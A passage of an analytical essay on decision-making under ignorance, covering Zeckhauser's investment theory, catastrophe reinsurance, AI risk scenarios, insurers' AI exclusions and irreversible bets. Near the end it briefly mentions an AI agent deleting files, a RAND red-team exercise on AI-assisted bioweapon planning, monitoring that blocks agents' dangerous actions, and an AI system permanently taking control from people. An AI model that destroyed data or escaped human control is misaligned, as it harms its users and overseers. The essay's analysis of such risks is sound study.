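Zeckhauser also argues mathematically that large price swings by themselves bring a profit on average. Since prices cannot fall below zero, he assumes that they move symmetrically in percentage terms, so that a rise from 100 to 150 is as likely as a fall from 100 to 67. The average of those two prices is about 108 (the essay gives 117 by mistake). An investment that was as likely to multiply your money by ten as to divide it by ten would leave you with about five times your stake on average. Zeckhauser concedes that investments need not behave this way. If buyers noticed one that did, they would bid up its price until much of the extra return disappeared.

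Summers doubts that long shots are good value in practice. Large bodies of research show that betting on outsiders at the racetrack and buying options that pay only after a big price move are both losing strategies, even though each has a limited loss and a large possible gain. He expects the objection that these are not really UU investments, so he turns to venture capital, which is closer to what Zeckhauser has in mind. He writes that the sector's returns have not been impressive except for a few highly skilled investors, and that people without access to the best firms are probably better off in index funds.

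Summers gives no figures for this claim, and Zeckhauser could accept it anyway, because he expects high returns mainly for people who have a complementary skill or invest alongside someone who does. They disagree more about how many readers can do either. Summers recalls Paul Samuelson asking whether it would be a good idea to publish research showing that 10% of alcoholics could safely drink again.

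Catastrophe insurance is a better test of whether hard-to-judge risks are cheap, because the models give an expected loss to compare with the price. Investors in USAA's 1997 hurricane bond received 5.76% a year above a standard interest rate, 9.1 times the expected loss of 0.63%. In 1999 the ratio was still 8.3. Froot also examined more than 4,000 reinsurance contracts from 1970 to 1998 and found that, when Buffett made his deal, the market-wide ratio of price to expected loss was almost exactly the same as his 6.3, so Buffett was selling at the going rate. Froot accepts that the models may have underestimated the risk, but the true expected loss would have to be about six times their estimate for that rate to be fair.

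Zeckhauser would attribute such prices to investors' fear of odds they cannot estimate, but this fits only part of the evidence. Premiums jumped after Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and had fallen by half from their peak by 1998, although nobody had learned to predict hurricanes or earthquakes. Froot (2001), in *The Market for Catastrophe Risk*, a later version of the same paper, prefers two other explanations: reinsurers had trouble raising capital, and the established ones had enough market power to keep prices up. Zeckhauser quotes a broker who said in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, that Buffett was charging up to 20 times the previous year's rates for hurricane cover. A shortage of capital after the disaster would also explain that increase.

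If Froot is right, the opportunity lasts only until capital returns. World Insurance Report's *Berkshire Hathaway loses its CEA business* reports that the Authority moved part of its reinsurance from Berkshire and another insurer to a group that quoted a lower rate. In 2024, Intelligent Insurer's *CEA earthquake program names reinsurance cost ca. 6.9% rate-on-line* reported that the Authority was budgeting about 6.9% of the cover a year. Berkshire had received 10.75%, though the two figures may be for different levels of risk. Catastrophe bonds, which Buffett undercut in 1996, are now a core part of the Authority's protection, and $1.305 billion of them is due to mature in 2026, according to Reinsurance News. Earthquake cover has become an ordinary investment, as corporate takeovers did once speculators had enough experience with them.

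### Do people really avoid the unknown?

The claim that UU investments are cheap also depends on Zeckhauser's view that most people avoid unknown odds. Some good evidence supports this view. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg showed that people prefer to bet on drawing a winning marble from an urn when they know the proportion of winning marbles, even if they may choose the winning colour for an urn whose proportions they don't know. This preference, called ambiguity aversion, is hard to justify, because with two colours, someone who chooses by tossing a coin has an even chance whatever the urn contains.

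Craig Fox and Amos Tversky found in 1995 that ambiguity aversion appears when people compare a bet with a clearer one, or themselves with someone who knows more, and seems to disappear otherwise. Zeckhauser answers that the aversion still matters if investors have other investments in mind. Professionals usually do, but someone whose friend offers her a share in a restaurant may not be comparing it with anything, so the aversion could be weakest in the private, one-off deals that Zeckhauser recommends most.

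Zeckhauser suggests that people avoid bets more as the bets become more ambiguous, and that UU investments therefore drive away almost everyone. In past experiments, many people preferred a 1% chance of $2,000 to a 2.5% chance of $1,000, although the second is worth more on average. Zeckhauser imagines replacing the 2.5% chance with an event that people can hardly judge, such as whether a 10,000-ton asteroid passed within 40,000 miles of the Earth in the past decade. He would adjust the distance until the typical guess was 3%. The second bet would then be worth $30 on average and the first $20, but he suspects that even more people would choose the first. He reports no results from such an experiment. It would also test only uncertainty, in which people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, because describing the bet tells people what could happen.

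Overconfidence works in the opposite direction. Zeckhauser asked his students to estimate quantities such as the area of Finland, and to give a range so wide that the true value should fall outside it only 2% of the time. It fell outside about 35% of the time, even when the students had heard a warning about overconfidence. People this overconfident will often invest in a UU situation without recognizing it, and pay too much. Zeckhauser agrees that they will make poor investments. But if ambiguity aversion lowers prices and overconfidence raises them, nobody can tell from psychology alone whether a given UU asset is cheap.

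People are also poor at remembering how they once judged a risk, which makes it hard to learn from past decisions. One to three years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Zeckhauser and the economist Kip Viscusi asked more than 300 Harvard students to compare the current risk of a massive terrorist attack with their estimate just before the attacks. The risk was now lower according to 31% of the students, and the same according to 26%. Zeckhauser concludes that these students misremembered, because *New York Times* articles from before the attacks contained virtually no suggestion that one was expected. He is probably right about most of them, but nobody recorded what the students thought at the time, and a few may have been worried. An investor can avoid this problem by writing down her estimates before she knows the result.

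Fear of blame has the least evidence behind it. Zeckhauser calls it "Monday morning quarterback risk", after the football fans who say on Monday what the team should have done on Sunday. He suggests that it may have helped keep Wall Street out of the earthquake deal. This is a reasonable guess, since Buffett ran his own company and had less blame to fear. But Zeckhauser offers no test of it, and the investors who wanted USAA's hurricane bond a year later were willing to risk looking foolish when the bond paid nine times the expected loss. There may have been few such investors, though. Froot reports that two large institutions bought much of the 1997 and 1998 issues, and one of them dropped out after the first year.

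## How should one prepare for outcomes nobody has thought of, including those of AI?

Investors can usually turn down a bet they dislike, but nobody can simply choose to avoid a war, a betrayal or a new disease. In *Grappling with Ignorance*, Roy and Zeckhauser (2015) therefore ask how people can protect themselves against outcomes they have not imagined. They call such an outcome a "consequential amazing development" (CAD). It is consequential if it is better or worse than the extreme events of a typical month, and amazing if the person affected had never contemplated it. A challenge to a duel would be a CAD today, but in seventeenth-century France it was only unusual. A CAD can also be welcome. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth Bennet and Mr Darcy cannot stand each other at first and have no idea that they will marry.

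Roy and Zeckhauser use the term "primary ignorance" for the state of people who do not realise that their list of outcomes is incomplete. These people take no precautions. Recognized ignorance is better, because people who know that something may be missing can at least prepare for a surprise.

Thinking ahead helps more with some kinds of CAD than others. Nobody could have thought of a deep CAD in advance. An example is the arrest of Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, which ends with his execution before he ever learns the charge. People could have thought of a conventional CAD with some effort. Roy and Zeckhauser's example is Napoleon's disaster in Russia, as Tolstoy tells it. Napoleon could have predicted it if he had not underestimated the winter and General Kutuzov. A blindered CAD is one that people should have seen but missed because of emotion or wishful thinking. The Trojans were so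 flattered by the wooden horse that they never asked whether soldiers were inside.

These categories are hard to apply, even in hindsight. Roy and Zeckhauser class as deep the moment in *Crime and Punishment* when the pawnbroker's sister walks in on Raskolnikov just after the murder. He had good information that she would be out, but a witness turning up is one of the first things a murderer should worry about. They also call the Trojans "blindered" in the text but describe the same event as a deep CAD in a footnote. People who have suffered a surprise have a motive to call it deep, because nobody can blame them for missing what no one could have imagined.

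Roy and Zeckhauser study ignorance through novels and plays because telling the subjects of an experiment that something unimaginable may happen puts them on their guard, which spoils the experiment. Fiction can show how people behave when a CAD occurs. Hamlet hesitates, then stabs the wrong man. Miss Havisham, jilted on her wedding day, spends her life guarding against a betrayal that has already happened. Fiction is no guide to how often CADs occur, though, because writers choose stories with surprises in them. Roy and Zeckhauser warn that everyday memory has the same bias. People retell the story of the wife who left a note saying she had gone for good, and forget the notes saying she had gone to the supermarket.

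### What is it worth to look for surprises?

Roy and Zeckhauser make four recommendations. The first is to learn about ignorance in general, from past surprises and from literature. The second is to scan each decision quickly for signs of a possible CAD: high stakes, an unfamiliar or complicated situation, or strong emotions. Most decisions, such as which shirt to wear, will pass at once. The third, for decisions that show these signs, is to think slowly and carefully about how likely a CAD is and how much it would matter. The fourth, if the threat still looks serious, is to change the decision, usually towards something more flexible or diversified. For example, a professor with an attractive offer from another university might go there as a visitor before resigning from her current job.

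They illustrate the benefit with a decision tree. A normal outcome is worth 1,000 and a CAD is worth 0 on average. Adjusting the choice to be more cautious lowers the value of a normal outcome to 960 but raises that of a CAD to 400. Careful thought subtracts 1, and adjusting the choice subtracts another 2.

| Result of the scan | Share of decisions | Chance of a CAD | Expected value after costs | Contribution to the total |
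|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 90% | 0.1% | 999 | 899.1 |
| Alarm, but careful thought finds little threat | 5% | 0.2% | 997 | 49.85 |
| Alarm confirmed and choice adjusted | 5% | 20% | 845 | 42.25 |

The contributions add up to an expected value of 991.2. Someone who ignores the whole problem has a 2.1% chance of a CAD and an expected value of 979. The expected loss from CADs therefore falls from 21 to 8.8, or by 58%.

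All of these inputs are hypothetical, and the saving depends mostly on one of them, the chance that a threatened decision ends in a CAD if the person leaves it alone. That chance must be 40% for the overall chance to be 2.1%. Adjusting the choice therefore halves the chance of a CAD, to 20%, as well as reducing the harm. If it only reduced the harm, and the chance was 20% either way, the saving would be 20% instead of 58%. If adjusting always halves the chance of a CAD, it is worthwhile only when the original chance is above about 6%, and a nervous person who adjusted every decision would end up worse off.

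The tree need not conflict with Zeckhauser's claim that nobody can sensibly give unknown states probabilities, because the 2.1% belongs to the catch-all and not to any one state. But Roy and Zeckhauser admit that base rates for CADs are extremely difficult to estimate, since most potential CADs never happen and those that do are usually unique. A government deciding about a new technology has no record of similar decisions to count. It would also need a figure like the 400, which means knowing how much a precaution would help against an event nobody has imagined. Roy and Zeckhauser reply that a crude estimate is better than none, which is reasonable for deciding whether to think harder but much less so for deciding how much to spend.

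### Can people write down the missing catastrophes?

One alternative is to list more of the possible outcomes. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose this for the most advanced AI systems, because they think many of the possible harms have not happened yet and nobody has thought of them. They sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those "God alone knows". They aim to move events from the last group into the second before they happen.

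Carpenter and colleagues base their proposal on an exercise in which the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a light wind from the southwest. No such attack had taken place. Under the proposal, an agency would write similar stories about AI, such as one in which a terrorist uses a chemistry model to make a nerve agent and leaves it in New York subway cars. Underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, would then estimate how likely each story is and what it would cost. The agency would combine their estimates with those for events that have already happened, publish the result and write the next story.

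The basic arithmetic is simple. If catastrophes of type k happen λₖ times a year on average and cost ξₖ each, the expected loss per year is

λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂ + λ₃ξ₃ + …

Suppose AI accidents so far have happened once every five years and cost $100 million each. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If someone then imagines a disaster that would cost $10 billion, and underwriters expect it once in 200 years, the expected loss rises by $50 million a year. An analyst who considered only past accidents would have missed most of the expected loss.

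Carpenter and colleagues find that, under reasonable assumptions about the cost of producing and assessing stories, their process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than history alone. Their analysis favours keeping the storytellers independent of the underwriters, working on several kinds of risk in parallel, and writing detailed stories that include what could have prevented the disaster. The process can also calm people by showing that a frightening story needs an implausible chain of events. These results come from a mathematical model that assumes nobody forgets an imagined event and the record of it contains everything an underwriter needs.

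Detail helps an underwriter estimate the damage, but every added detail makes the story less likely. The chance of a bomb at that corner at that hour is practically zero, so the underwriter has to judge how many similar attacks the story stands for. Two underwriters who agree about everything in the story could judge this differently, and their estimates could then differ a hundredfold. Carpenter and colleagues raise a version of this problem when they ask which details are enough to infer an event's severity and frequency.

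The estimates may also go out of date quickly. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 exercise by Mouton, Lucas and Guest at the research institute RAND, in which researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to them. Today's models are far more capable, so an underwriter who relied on that result would probably underestimate the risk. The agency also cannot learn from any number of stories how many catastrophes remain unimagined. The method works on conventional CADs and perhaps on blindered ones, but Carpenter and colleagues accept that it cannot remove the deeper ignorance.

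### What have insurers done about AI?

Many insurers have been trying to avoid AI risks instead of pricing them. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked US regulators for permission to leave these risks out of corporate policies. AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI was a broad technology and that claims would probably increase. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers made similar requests, and that states approved more than 80% of them. Some exclusions took effect in January 2026.

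That year the Insurance Services Office, whose standard wording many American insurers use, also introduced an optional exclusion for losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence", according to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026). Berkley's version is much broader. The trade newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence reports that it removes cover for directors' and professional liability whenever a claim arises from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI.

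This looks like what Zeckhauser predicts: ignorance drives competitors away and leaves high returns for anyone bold enough to stay. But Berkshire is among those leaving, even though it took the California earthquake contract that other firms had refused. The two risks differ in ways that matter in his theory. Nobody has inside information about earthquakes, but a company that buys AI cover knows much better than its insurer how carelessly it uses AI. The earthquake contract also had a fixed maximum loss, while a fault in one widely used AI model could bring claims under thousands of policies at once.

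Insurers that exclude AI from a policy may still be willing to insure it, because the exclusion allows them to charge for that cover later. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that people generally assume most business liability policies cover AI, although insurers never priced it separately. Declining to cover AI at all may also be wise. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI site, recalls that insurers who covered mortgage derivatives they could not assess lost heavily in 2008, and that some needed bailouts.

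New firms have started to fill the gap. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block dangerous actions and insure the risk that remains. The monitoring is a complementary skill in Zeckhauser's sense, because it reduces both the losses and the customer's advantage in information. Harbor's approach fits his theory better than the large insurers' retreat. But $10 million is very little compared with the billions in claims that those insurers fear, and it will take years of premiums and claims to learn whether Harbor was a good investment.

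The retreat is also incomplete. In September 2026, Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI and that the market had no clear standard. An insurer with such a policy may be carrying the risk without charging for it, and its customers may not know whether they are covered. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*, quotes Erin Kenneally as saying that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies. Kenneally has a commercial interest in saying so, since her company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, but Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, also found that most clients had not checked their cover. In Roy and Zeckhauser's terms, these companies are in primary ignorance.

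### How can a government act without the odds?

Governments cannot exclude AI risks the way an insurer can exclude them from a policy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose work Carpenter and colleagues discuss, argues that regulators must accept that some probabilities will stay unknown. Regulators can sometimes decide without knowing them. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth adopting whatever the probabilities are.

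When the range includes both large gains and disasters, one possible rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls thought this rule suitable only when the odds are unknown, the chooser cares little about what she gives up, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. Sunstein points out that the second condition usually fails in regulation. Banning AI to prevent its worst outcomes would also give up large gains in health and wealth, and a country that spent whatever it took to remove one possible catastrophe might have nothing left for the next. He favours weighing how much worse the worst case is against what is lost by avoiding it, and he accepts strong precautions where the possible harm is catastrophic and waiting would be imprudent.

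This advice is sensible under uncertainty, but it requires a list of the possible outcomes. In ignorance, the regulator does not know the worst case of either option. A ban on AI may also have an unlisted worst case, such as a pandemic that an AI-designed vaccine would have stopped.

In *The Implications of Uncertainty and Ignorance for Solar Geoengineering*, Zeckhauser and Wagner discuss cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Both doing this and letting the climate warm could have consequences that nobody can list. They reject the precautionary principle, which they read as "do not proceed", because it mainly protects officials from blame. They argue that errors of commission and omission should have equal weight. A cancer patient who wants to survive should accept an experimental treatment that adds 4 percentage points to the risk of dying from treatment if it improves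 long-run survival by 6 percentage points. For geoengineering, they recommend research, then experiments unless the research turns up a serious danger.

Using a model they were still developing, they also reach the surprising conclusion that greater uncertainty about geoengineering makes it more attractive. They explain that this uncertainty is strongly correlated with uncertainty about climate change, which they think is likely to matter far more. If the unknown harms of geoengineering were unrelated to how badly the climate turned out, greater uncertainty about them would be no reason to proceed.

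Equal weighting also applies to AI, but the argument from correlation is harder to apply. The climate gets more dangerous while people wait, whereas an AI system does no damage until someone builds it, although in the meantime a disease it might have cured continues to kill, and a rival may build it anyway. Equal weighting also doesn't settle which side is right about AI, because people disagree about what counts as inaction. For a company, it means not building the system, while for a government it means letting the company go ahead. Equal weighting only requires each of them to consider the harm its inaction could cause.

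Another approach is to prepare for damage without predicting its cause. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and reject the view that it is a separate, possibly superintelligent species. They argue for making society resilient, so that it can absorb harm and recover, over trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls for a broad portfolio of defences, of which alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) is only one, and describes resilience as the most neglected.

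Resilience is a good way to prepare under ignorance. A hospital that can run for a week without its computers is safer whether the cause is a cyberattack, a faulty update or something nobody has imagined. Planners still need to list what might stop working, but that list is much shorter than a list of possible causes. Resilience can also be good value. Roy and Zeckhauser cite an estimate that each dollar of US federal grants for reducing disaster damage brings four dollars of benefits. However, backup systems would do little against an engineered disease, and no kind of resilience helps after an irrecoverable loss.

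### When is it acceptable for a bridge to fall?

Zeckhauser remarks that an engineer whose bridges never fall is building them too strong, which makes sense when there are many bridges. Suppose a country has 1,000, each with a 1% chance of collapsing. Strengthening a bridge costs $2 million and removes the danger, while a collapse costs $100 million in all. Strengthening every bridge would cost $2 billion and prevent about ten collapses, which would have cost $1 billion, so the country should accept the collapses. It can rebuild after each one and learn from the wreckage. If no bridge ever fell, that would be good evidence that the engineers were spending too much.

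None of this holds for a single loss that nobody can reverse. A society might repeatedly stake everything it has on a new technology, each time with a 99% chance of becoming 5% richer and a 1% chance of losing everything for good. Every bet is favourable on average, and after 100 of them the society's expected wealth is about 48 times what it started with. But the chance that it has survived is only 37%. The average is high because the society is extremely rich in the minority of possible futures where it survives. An investor following the Kelly rule would refuse such a bet, since she never stakes all her capital where she could lose it.

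A clean record is also much weaker evidence of safety here. A society that has survived ten such bets has learned little, because it had a 90% chance of surviving them all. It cannot learn from a failure either, because no one would be left to apply the lesson. Most of the people who would suffer from an AI catastrophe also had no say in the bet, whereas an investor normally risks her own money.

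Many AI failures resemble the failures of ordinary bridges. If a company's AI agent deletes some files or its chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund, the company can fix the mistake, and a policy that allowed no such failures would give up too many of AI's benefits. That argument doesn't hold for an AI system that could permanently take control away from people. Much of the disagreement about AI policy is about how likely such a loss of control is, and Zeckhauser's reasoning about investments doesn't settle that.

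People can't always avoid irreversible risks, because sometimes every option carries one, as Zeckhauser and Wagner's climate example shows. The chooser then has to compare the dangers as well as she can. Where she has a safer option, she can add a question to Roy and Zeckhauser's quick scan: if this goes wrong in a way I haven't thought of, will anyone be able to undo it? She may be able to answer without knowing what the surprise would be. For example, a trial in one hospital, with the old system still running, is easier to undo than a change to every hospital at once.
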